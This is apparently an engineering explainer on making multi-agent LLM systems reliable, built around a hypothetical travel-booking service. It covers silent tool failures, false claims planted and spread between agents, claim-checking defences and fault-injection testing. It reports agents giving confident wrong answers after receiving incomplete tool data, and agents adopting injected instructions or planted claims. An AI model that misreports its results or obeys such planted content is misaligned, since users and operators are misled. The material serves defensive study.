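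Further retries add almost nothing, because the harness can't retry a failure it hasn't detected. Silent failures affect 0.4% of steps, which caps the success rate at 95.3% however often the harness retries the other failures. Detecting 95% of failures would raise the success rate to 98.4% with only one retry. When a booking still goes wrong after one retry, the cause is nearly always a silent failure, so the customer will probably get a normal-looking confirmation of the wrong trip.

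### Why shared dependencies break the calculation

Comparing two tools' outputs catches fewer errors when the tools fail for the same reason. Suppose two flight-search APIs each return a wrong fare 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same request in 0.04% of cases. If half of each API's errors come from a data supplier they share, both are wrong in about 1% of cases, 25 times as often. When the supplier is at fault, both APIs will probably return the same wrong fare, so comparing them won't expose the error.

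A shared dependency doesn't always lower the proportion of jobs that succeed, because it can concentrate many failures in the same few jobs. But it makes retries and second opinions less useful, since they only help if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six multi-agent workflows questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and inserted a factual error either into the input that the agents shared or into one agent's input. An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4.

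Asking several models and taking a vote is a common remedy for unreliable agents. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested it in *More Agents, More Reliable?* on a pipeline that reads a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page. Three models read the same saved page, and a program kept each statement that a majority of them reported. Over nine substances with ten runs each, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7, and a small Qwen model made 30.

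The vote corrected 36 of those 37 failures, but it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. The remaining failure happened when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The program then needed both remaining models to agree, so it lost a hazard statement that one of them had omitted.

The whole arrangement fails if the program that counts the votes fails, or if that program works but at least two models are wrong. Adding models can only reduce the second risk. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a counting program that failed on 5% of requests would largely erase the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model. And if an earlier agent had opened the page for the wrong chemical, all three models would have agreed on the wrong statements.

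### What happens when messages between agents go wrong

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 executions of 100 tasks, including web shopping, site administration and software repair. They made messages between agents arrive late, incomplete, altered or not at all, without changing the models or tools. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure.

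That figure depends heavily on the experiment's design. It averages results from three arrangements of agents, two of which had no spare path for a lost message, and it includes some tasks the agents would have failed anyway. It also doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share varied greatly with the type of fault.

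| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
| The content has changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence arrives too late or never | 0% |

Ordinary software can detect a missing message because the receiving agent is left waiting, but an incomplete message still looks normal, so the next agent continues. In one run, a well-formed message lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the checking agent accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence behind it was incomplete. Some failures involving incomplete messages are therefore failures to justify an answer, which matter more for a payment than for a casual question.

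If every failure in the twelve-step booking were of this kind, the harness would detect only about 24% of them, and one retry would raise the success rate from 78% to 83%.

### Changing the topology or the model

A system's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. Zhou and colleagues compared three:

- In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent.
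- The flat topology has the same chain plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the decision agent.
- In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, then checks the returned evidence and decides.

When faults occurred, the flat topology completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. Nearly all of this advantage came from cases where the fault affected the worker's handoff of evidence. The flat topology's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others' when that evidence was lost, and about 42 points higher when it was corrupted. When the fault affected an earlier message, the difference was less than one point, because both paths depended on the same damaged information.

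The experiment was bound to favour the flat topology because five of its six main faults affected the evidence handoff, and the direct link carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault occurred. Adding such a link should bring a large gain on that handoff and very little elsewhere.

Changing the model helped much less than switching to the flat topology. In 1,408 matched cases, the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching between the three models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. All three were economical open-weight models, so a stronger one might rescue more. But even a stronger model couldn't use evidence that never reached it, unless it could fetch that evidence again.

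Some agents in the site-administration tasks could recover when a tool's reply got lost while they were still browsing. Of 110 such runs, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no further table failed. When evidence got lost after the browsing had finished, no agent went back for it, and all 110 runs failed.

The direct link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the sequential topology and 16.6% with the flat one. Silent failures made up more than half of the failures that remained. A second path mostly fixes failures that the harness could have detected anyway.

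### Predicting which agent will pass an error on

An agent may correct an error in its input, repeat it or make it worse. Yu and colleagues measure this response for each agent and combine the measurements to predict how the error will affect the final answer. They call the method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

REPA runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A separate model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From about a hundred such measurements, the method estimates how strongly each agent responds. The equation in words is:

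*Change in an agent's output = the agent's response × (change from the inserted error + changes passed on by earlier agents).*

The calculation goes through the agents in order and uses each predicted output as part of the next agent's input. This is the same as multiplying the responses along each path from the error to the final answer, then adding the results. If the search agent passes on 50% of an error and the planning agent passes on 80% of what it receives, the final answer contains 40% of the error. If 30% of the error also reaches the planning agent by another route, that route adds 24%, for a total of 64%. The real method does this for four kinds of error at once, since a factual error in an agent's input can lead the agent to invent something else in its output.

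On new questions, REPA was good at ranking situations by how much an error would change the final answer. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicts the final change directly from the inserted error. REPA was much less accurate in predicting the size of the change. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the direct method's 0.25 to 0.26.

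A ranking is enough to decide where to intervene. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose own output had changed most. In another test, repairing only one agent raised accuracy from 17% to about 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%.

They also used REPA to decide which agent should receive extra documents. Giving the documents to that one agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over using no documents, and used 16% more tokens. Giving them to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one. Accuracy was then 2 points higher with one model, 4 points lower with another, and clearly higher with the third.

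These experiments used question answering and three Qwen models, so they don't show how well REPA predicts errors that come through tools. The measurements also go out of date when an agent changes. The travel company could measure its own agents after each release, but the hotel firm may replace its agent on any night. It makes more sense for the company to treat the hotel agent as a source of errors and measure how its own agents respond to them.

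### When a false claim grows

REPA follows a job through once, with any repeated discussion unrolled into separate steps. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, instead ask whether a false claim will grow or die out as agents keep exchanging messages. Their model needs three numbers:

- Transmission is the chance that an agent with the false claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round.
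- Correction is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round.
- The spectral radius measures how strongly the network can multiply a claim. If every agent exchanges messages with the same number of others, it equals that number. In other two-way networks, it lies between the average number of contacts and the largest.

While few agents hold the claim, an agent's chance of holding it next round is roughly the chance that it already held the claim and kept it, plus the transmission rate times the sum of the chances that each agent it reads holds the claim. The expected number of agents holding the claim therefore grows each round by a factor of about 1 − correction + transmission × spectral radius. The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, which happens when transmission × spectral radius is greater than correction.

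Here is the calculation for four agents with a transmission rate of 0.2 and a correction rate of 0.5:

| | Every agent talks to every other | Agents in a line, talking both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 3 | 1.62 |
| Transmission × spectral radius | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth factor per round | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Result | The claim grows | The claim dies out |

If each agent starts with a 10% chance of holding the claim, correction halves that to 5% in one round. In the fully connected network, each of an agent's three neighbours adds 2 percentage points, bringing the chance to 11%. In the line, the two middle agents end up at 9% and the two end agents at 7%.

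A correction rate of 0.5 is far higher than the rates Xie and colleagues fitted without a defence, which were between 0 and 0.1. Transmission rates were between about 0.2 and 1. At those rates, a claim would grow even between two agents that read each other's messages. Changing which agents read each other's messages can therefore stop a claim only if the agents also become much better at correcting it. The measured correction rates may be unusually low, though, because some experiments used a meaningless codeword that agents had no reason to correct, and others used false claims presented as company policy or urgent security advice.

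The condition also doesn't cover one-way pipelines. A chain in which no agent reads a later agent's output has a spectral radius of zero, so the formula predicts that a claim cannot grow. Yet in a five-agent chain, 92% of agents held the codeword at the end. A claim can do harm without multiplying if it reaches the last agent. For a single pass, an operator can instead multiply the transmission rates of the handoffs to estimate the chance that a claim gets through. At 0.9 per handoff, a claim survives three handoffs 73% of the time, and at 0.2, less than 1% of the time.

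How far a false claim spreads also depends on where it starts. In a star topology, where a central agent exchanges messages with several outer ones, a false claim planted in the central agent reached every agent. When the experimenters planted it in an outer agent, the average spread was 9.7% in one software framework and 15.9% in another.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that ordinary errors can shrink as agents revise each other's work. Across 250 three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported claims dropped from 0.422 to 0.272. Of the changes agents made to individual claims, 54.6% corrected or weakened the claim and 7.3% made it worse. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted true statements.

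The fall in the score is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model's average matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first and LLaMA-3-70B always last in the three-agent chains. The last answer may therefore have been better because a different model wrote it. Still, the claim-level results make it unlikely that every small mistake takes over a system, particularly if nobody has presented it as an instruction.

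### How well containment works

To stop false claims, Xie and colleagues put a program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It lets confirmed claims through, but blocks those that contradict the record and returns them to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The program has three modes for handling uncertain claims: the fast mode forwards them with a warning, the strict mode verifies all of them, and the balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents, such as the one that makes the final decision.

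The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the attack. The third column counts only runs that also produced a usable result.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checks, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
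| Claim checks, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| A filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Limits on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The defences in the last two rows mostly worked by preventing the system from finishing, so counting only stopped attacks is misleading. The strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens as the fast mode and contains the claim in about 5% more runs. The averages also obscure weaker results, such as those on the LangGraph framework, where even the strict mode let through 23% of attacks disguised as security warnings.

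Blocking mattered more than detection alone. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the blocking and rollback, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

In one LangGraph test, the fast mode reduced transmission from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that held the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. Because the fitted correction rate was zero, the cascade condition still predicts that the claim will spread. The fast mode worked because the job ended before the claim had spread far, so a longer job might need stricter checks.

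An operator may not match these results. The program checked uncertain claims against a purpose-built knowledge base, but the travel company can check tomorrow's fares only with its suppliers.

### Why extra paths can help or harm

The communication-fault study favours a second path between agents, while the cascade condition favours fewer links. These results differ because an extra path gives a message another chance to succeed, whether it is true or false. If each of two paths independently loses a message 10% of the time, the receiver misses the evidence 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single path. But if each path carries a false claim that the receiver independently adopts with probability 20%, the second path raises the chance of adopting it from 20% to 36%.

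Requiring the two paths to agree has the opposite effect. If their errors are independent, a false claim gets through only 4% of the time, but the receiver lacks the evidence it needs 19% of the time. The chemical-hazard vote failed this way when the server error left it with two answers.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when agents can have enough neighbours to correct errors by voting, but few enough to stop false claims from spreading. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. An agent with a false claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before dropping it. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, each must have fewer than 25 neighbours,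 so a network with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meets both requirements. If they adopt two thirds, each can have at most 12, so no network meets both.

The upper limit depends on how agents divide their communication. If each agent has a fixed amount to split among its neighbours, adding links makes each link weaker, and the threshold for growth stays the same. The lower limit is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that opinions are independent, and agents running on the same model often make the same mistakes.

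Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3. As the number of neighbours rose from two to four to five, the average number that adopted a planted claim rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67, while the share of exposed neighbours that adopted it stayed at one third. This confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it doesn't show how readily real agents adopt planted claims, because the prompts displayed a reliability score for each source and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions.

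For an operator, it matters whether a link carries a copy of the evidence or repeats an agent's opinion. The flat topology's extra link carries the worker's own evidence in one direction and creates no loop, so the topology's spectral radius stays at zero. A group chat in which every agent reads every other agent's summary adds many loops but no new evidence. If one copy of a message is missing, the receiver can check the other and use it, but if the copies disagree, the system should fetch the information again from its source.

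### Where to put checks, source records and rollback

Checking every message with a second model would be expensive, and the evidence suggests that checks matter most at three points. The first is before a message reaches the planning agent, because a false claim in a central agent can spread to all the others. The second is the last point at which the system can fetch fresh evidence, since the runs that lost evidence after browsing could not recover it. The third is just before an action that is hard to undo.

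In the travel system, the checks could look like this:

| Place | What the harness checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flight offers reach the planning agent | Fare, currency, tax status and time of quote are all present and recent | Search again, then use the second API |
| Hotel quotes reach the planning agent | Dates, number of guests and price limit match the request | Ask the hotel agent for a corrected quote |
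| The customer sees the trip | The total matches a sum of the suppliers' original prices | Correct the total before showing it |
| The booking agent pays | A fresh quote matches the price the customer approved | Stop and ask the customer again |

Ordinary code can run all of these checks because the handoffs use fixed fields. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives some support for relying on structured data. Systems whose agents coordinated made 22.7% fewer errors on average, while agents that worked separately showed no reduction. The reduction was largest on financial tasks, at 31.4%, where structured numbers are easier to verify.

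Delivery checks and completeness checks fix different problems. In a smaller study of 106 failures by Zhou and colleagues, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9%. Checking the evidence and fetching it again when something was missing or wrong fixed the other 32.1%. In normal runs, fetching again only after a failed check used 13% to 15% fewer network requests than fetching everything twice.

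The replacement has to come by a route that the fault hasn't reached. In the sequential topology, the combined defence rescued all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first delivery, and none of 18 when it also hit the replacement. In the travel system, querying the same API again would not reveal that the supplier has started quoting fares without tax, so the fresh quote before payment should come from the airline's own booking system if possible.

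Source records let agents check whether two pieces of evidence are independent. For every fare, date and booking reference, the harness should store the supplier, the time, the original reply and any earlier values used to calculate it. If the search agent reports a fare and the planning agent repeats it in a summary, the records show that both figures came from the same quote. Without the records, a later agent could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

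The records also help people find the agent that made the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found that the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error. An engineer who fixes the agent where the symptom appeared will often fix the wrong one.

When a check finds a false value, the system has to undo whatever depended on it. Correcting only the value itself leaves the old one in other agents' prompts and in any totals calculated from it. A rollback could work as follows:

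1. Mark the value as rejected and block further messages that contain it.
2. Use the source records to find every result that depends on it.
3. Restart the affected agents from a saved state that doesn't contain the value.
4. Fetch a new value from an unaffected source and repeat only the affected steps.
5. Look up any outside actions based on the old value, and cancel them or pass them to an employee.

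Rolling back earlier leaves less contaminated work to undo. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, agents had done an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth.

Suppose the €240 fare to Oslo actually costs €300 with tax, while another airline offers a flight for €270 in total. If the harness detects this before the customer confirms, it rejects the first fare, reruns the comparison and shows the €270 flight. It can keep the hotel hold if the dates are the same. If the company has already bought the first ticket, an employee has to find out whether the airline will cancel it and who pays the difference.

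## Testing the system with deliberate tool failures

Suppose the travel company makes a hundred test bookings on a day when every supplier's service is working, and all of them succeed. This shows that the company's agents can book trips, but not whether its retries, idempotency keys and checks before payment work, because there were no failures for them to handle.

A good score with working tools doesn't predict a good score with faulty ones. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks, first with working tools and then with four kinds of fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools, more than any other model, but averaged 22% with faults, behind GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

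Fault injection means deliberately causing failures under controlled conditions to see how a system responds. Zhou and colleagues point out that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to wait for in a live system. The reply to a payment request may get lost only once in thousands of bookings, but a test program can cause 300 such losses in an evening.

### Running a fault-injection test

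1. List everything a job depends on, including the model's own API, the handoffs between agents and any supplier behind a supplier.
2. For each dependency, choose at least one reported failure and one silent failure, and decide whether it clears up or persists.
3. Choose the point where the fault enters.
4. Run the same request from the same starting data with and without the fault, several times each.
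5. Confirm from a log that the fault took effect.
6. Compare the final state of the outside systems, and the answer the customer received, with what they should be.

Where a fault enters the system determines which parts the test exercises. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can inject faults between agents, between an agent and its model, and between an agent and its tools. In the travel system, a payment fault has to enter between the company's wrapper and the payment provider to test the idempotency key. If the injector returns an error before the request reaches the wrapper, the test shows only how the agent reacts.

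Some tests must also let the request reach the tool before the injector causes a fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector that reads each call, decides whether to apply a fault, acts on that decision and writes a log entry. Its timing faults either happen before the call is sent or replace the call, so they can't reproduce a payment that succeeds but whose reply is lost. To test that case, the injector has to forward the payment request and then drop the reply.

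Comparing a run that has a tool failure with a single fault-free run can overstate the failure's effect, because agents often behave differently on a second attempt even when nothing fails. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run, a difference of under four points that could be chance. Without the second fault-free run, a tester would attribute all of the roughly 40% of mismatches to the timeout. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

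Some planned faults never happen, and others have no effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents on a real file system, real databases and a local web server. In 118 of 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The injector cut results short in another 307 runs, but in 84 of them this changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Their published rates include the runs where the fault never happened or changed nothing, so they probably understate the harm. Xu had to run a second experiment because the first did not directly record whether the injector had dropped or delayed a reply.

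The last step needs to compare both the final state and the agent's answer with what was expected. When Kraishan's injector returned wrong values, 60.4% of runs still ended in the expected state, close to the fault-free figure, because a wrong value that an agent only reads changes only what it tells the user. A check on the state alone would miss that error, but the state still needs checking to catch problems such as a second booking, which the answer would not reveal.

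Even a check on the state can be too narrow. In a sample task from *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and a program checks that this flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. An agent that also booked Bob on another flight would pass. The travel company should therefore count every booking and charge in the supplier's records, including any that shouldn't exist.

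Knowing the right answer also makes grading more consistent. Two models agreed on 67% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs when they sorted them by behaviour, such as "retry loop" or "drift", and on 94% when they compared the final answers with the known ones.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Runs that end correctly, or stop and report the problem when no other course exists, as a share of runs in which the fault took effect |
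| Silent-failure rate | Runs that report success with a wrong answer or final state, as a share of the same runs |
| Duplicate actions | Requested actions that appear more than once in the supplier's own records, as a share of all requested actions |
| Unnecessary calls | Calls after the fault, minus the fewest that could have finished the job |
| Extent of damage | Wrong bookings, payments and records per run, the money involved, and the worst single run |

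Agents with similar recovery rates can fail in very different ways. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 reached the right answer in 67.6% of runs with faults and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%. But Haiku gave a confident wrong answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek, which more often reported that it had failed.

Zhu and colleagues measure wasted effort with a recovery cost between 0 and 1. If the shortest recovery takes three calls and the agent succeeds in four, the cost is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A failed run scores 1. Counting only repeated calls with identical arguments would miss most of the waste. In up to 22.2% of Kraishan's runs with a given fault, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row, but it used the same arguments each time in fewer than 2%.

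Damage includes what Xu calls orphaned effects, actions that took place but that the harness has no record of finishing. For example, a customer may have a hotel room that the travel company doesn't know about and won't cancel.

### What the main test suites break

Kraishan's Loud/Quiet, Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze, Kaynar and colleagues' RetryRealistic and Gupta's ReliabilityBench are test suites that break tools. ReliabilityBench also rewords the requests. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a suite that damages replies from the model's own API. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) corrupt agents' instructions, outputs and messages. MCP-Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, injects no failures, but its real MCP servers produce errors of their own.

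| Suite | What it breaks | Size | How it scores a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud/Quiet | One tool call: a timeout, missing tool, renamed argument or wrong value | 24 tasks, 6 models, 1,920 runs | Final state, compared with the same model's fault-free run |
| ToolMaze | Chosen tools, with an error or a wrong result, once or permanently | 400 tasks in 5 conditions, 9 models | Task completion, valid recovery and wasted calls |
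| RetryRealistic | File, database, web and shell calls, in 9 ways | 30 tasks, 4 models, 2,100 runs with faults | Final answer, compared with the known one |
| ReliabilityBench | Up to a fifth of tool calls | 20 tasks, 2 older models, 1,280 runs | A program's check of the final state |
| AgentChaos | The model's replies | 65 fault settings, 5 agent systems, 4 models | Loss of points on an ordinary benchmark |
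| MAS-FIRE | Instructions, outputs and message routes | 15 faults, 3 agent systems, 2 models | Resilience of the system and of each defence |
| MCP-Atlas | Nothing on purpose | 1,000 tasks, 36 servers, 220 tools | Share of expected facts in the answer, with 75% to pass |

### Silent faults do the most harm

Agents in Loud/Quiet treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly. In ToolMaze, with a prompt that warned of failures, agents recovered from 81% of temporary faults that came with an error and about 28% of those that didn't. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which injects faults between agents and MCP tools, agents passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only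 4.8 when it returned bad data.

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a tool returned only part of its data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. After incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so they had apparently accepted the first result. To test this, the researchers kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the reply. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

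These four suites use different tasks and mostly different models, so the agreement among their results is fairly strong evidence. An operator with time for only a few tests should mostly test failures in which the tool returns a result that looks normal.

### Faults in the model's replies and in agents' instructions

AgentChaos lets the agents' requests reach the model and then returns an error, an empty reply or a reply cut to 30% of its length. The shortened replies caused the largest losses and were the hardest to trace. Diagnostic methods identified them only 4.3% of the time.

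AgentChaos compared four multi-agent systems running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A one-way pipeline lost 48.6 percentage points on a set of short programming problems, while the other three systems lost between 18.5 and 24.2. The paper's table shows that the pipeline came last with all four models tested, but the order of the other three varied, although the text says it stayed the same. Jia and colleagues also report that designs in which agents revisit their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear designs collapse. Both comparisons use complete systems that differ in more than their structure, so the size of the gap may have other causes.

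One MAS-FIRE fault adds an instruction to accept everything a particular agent sends. According to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness with this fault and the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, perhaps because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. Both models are now old, but an engineer at the travel company could easily introduce the same fault by accident, for example by telling the planning agent to treat the hotel agent's confirmations as final.

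### Scores on live servers

The best model on Scale AI's MCP-Atlas leaderboard passes 83.6% of tasks. Scale AI's earlier *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.3%. Some of the increase may come from changes Scale AI made in April 2026, when it upgraded the model that judges answers, replaced a 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls, and added retries for temporary tool errors. It then re-scored every model on the leaderboard. The retries make the ranking fairer, but they remove some of the failures that would have tested whether an agent can recover on its own.

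Scores from other groups may cover different tasks. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that only 89 of the 500 public tasks run fully on the benchmark's 20 default servers, because the other tasks need credentials or special data.

### Testing the defences

Results differ on whether a warning in the prompt helps. In ToolMaze, a prompt that described possible failures and ways to recover raised every model's overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with temporary silent faults rose from 7% to 43%. Kraishan added one line asking two models to check each result, with no measurable effect. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but left them at about 40% when data was incomplete.

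The ToolMaze prompt was more specific, and some of that suite's wrong results may be easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count. A model that checks the result can recognise such a count as impossible, but a fare that omits tax looks like any other fare.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a second, stronger model to watch for problems, and code that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong ones fell to 10.8%. These additions required an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps. With incomplete data, wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the second model stepped in only after an error and the code compared answers only with the rows that had arrived, which they matched.

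Checking the tool's result itself can help more. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested this on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, using recent DeepSeek and Qwen models. When a result was bad, the harness added a note describing the problem and listing tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, a large gain, although most tasks still failed.

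### A test matrix for the travel system

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends written acceptance criteria for each failure scenario. If the travel company writes them before the tests, nobody can later reinterpret a bad result as acceptable. Its first matrix might look like this:

| Injected fault | The run passes if | Runs |
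|---|---|---|
| None | The customer gets one correct trip and no false alarm | 300 |
| Flight search is unavailable twice, then works | The agent finds the right offer within three searches | 60 |
| Flight search leaves tax out of its fares | The customer sees the full price before paying | 300 |
| A payment succeeds but the reply gets lost | The provider's records show one charge, and the customer has a ticket | 300 |
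| A payment takes effect two minutes late | There is one charge, with a ticket or an open case for an employee | 300 |
| The hotel agent confirms a room that doesn't exist | The hotel receives no money, and the customer learns of the problem | 300 |
| The hotel agent sends new bank details | No money goes to the new account | 10 |
| A handoff loses the cancellation deadline | The system gets a new quote before the customer sees the trip | 60 |
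| The calendar refuses an entry | The customer receives an itinerary by email | 60 |

The bank-details test needs few runs because the payment wrapper blocks payments to new accounts, whatever the model writes. The number of runs for each of the other tests depends on how serious a failure would be.

The model calls may be cheap. Gupta's 1,280 runs cost less than $10, though they used small tasks and old models. Engineers' time will probably cost more, since they have to build a test copy of each service and reset its data after every run.

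### What the number of runs permits

Suppose the company runs the lost-reply test 300 times and sees no double charge. If the true rate of double charges were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so 60 runs give 5% and 3,000 give 0.1%. One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would then need about 475 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

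The bound applies only to the tested condition. If the provider loses one reply in 1,000 payments, and the system charges twice after 1% of lost replies, that makes one double charge in 100,000 payments. Fault injection can't measure how often the provider loses replies, so that rate has to come from records of live use.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. Thirty repeats of ten requests make 300 runs, but if each request always succeeds or always fails, the company has in effect tested only ten cases, and the upper bound is 26%. Kraishan's 58.8% detection rate comes from 374 runs, which would give a margin of about 5 points if they were independent. Allowing for the repeated tasks, the margin is about 13 points, the same as for 57 independent runs. The company should vary the routes, dates and wording instead of repeating the Oslo trip.

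Small tests can also produce false rankings. Gupta concludes that rate limits harm agents more than timeouts do, because agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts. Each condition had 80 runs, so the difference is only four passes (75 against 79), which chance could easily explain.

When the company compares two versions of its system, it can make better use of a small budget by running each request with both versions as a matched pair. Only pairs with different outcomes help show which version is better. Suppose that, of 80 requests, 66 give the same result with both versions, 12 succeed only with the new version, and 2 succeed only with the old one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time.

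### Where the results stop applying

Engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, and they may misjudge how common each one is. Kaynar and colleagues' overall rate of 17.3% for confident wrong answers is an average across nine faults, including incomplete data at 38.3% and a locked database at 6.1%. A company whose suppliers often return incomplete data should expect a higher rate. The travel company can base its mix of faults on its past incidents, which is better than guessing, but its records are most likely to miss silent failures.

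Simulated services are also simpler than live ones. Gupta notes that the ReliabilityBench tasks lack outside APIs, authentication and data that changes in real time. A supplier's test environment can also differ from its live service, for example by deleting idempotency keys much sooner, so the company should compare such settings before it trusts a result. It can also make a few small real bookings and cancel them to check the ordinary path through the live services.

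A test result may no longer hold after a model, prompt or tool changes. AWS recommends running fault-injection tests at least monthly. In separate guidance, AWS recommends blocking a release if the system handles failures worse than before, and adding new scenarios from real incidents every quarter. The travel company doesn't have to repeat the whole test matrix after every change. It needs to run only the calendar and fault-free tests for a new calendar plugin, and everything except the bank-details test for a new model. The hotel firm can change its agent without telling anyone, so tests involving that agent need a fixed schedule.

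## Deciding when a tool update needs new approval

A new version of a tool can pass every test in the travel company's matrix and still give an agent a power that nobody meant to grant, because those tests cover only the calls that agents already make. Re-approval, a new decision by a person or under a policy to allow a changed tool, should depend on the calls that agents could make with the new version.

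### Why backward compatibility is the wrong test

An update is backward compatible if every call that worked before still works. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a user's computer, met that standard when it moved from version 0.1.34 to 0.1.35. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compares the two versions' schemas for the `execute_command` tool. The old schema accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. The new one also accepts `shell`, which can be any text and selects the program that interprets the command.

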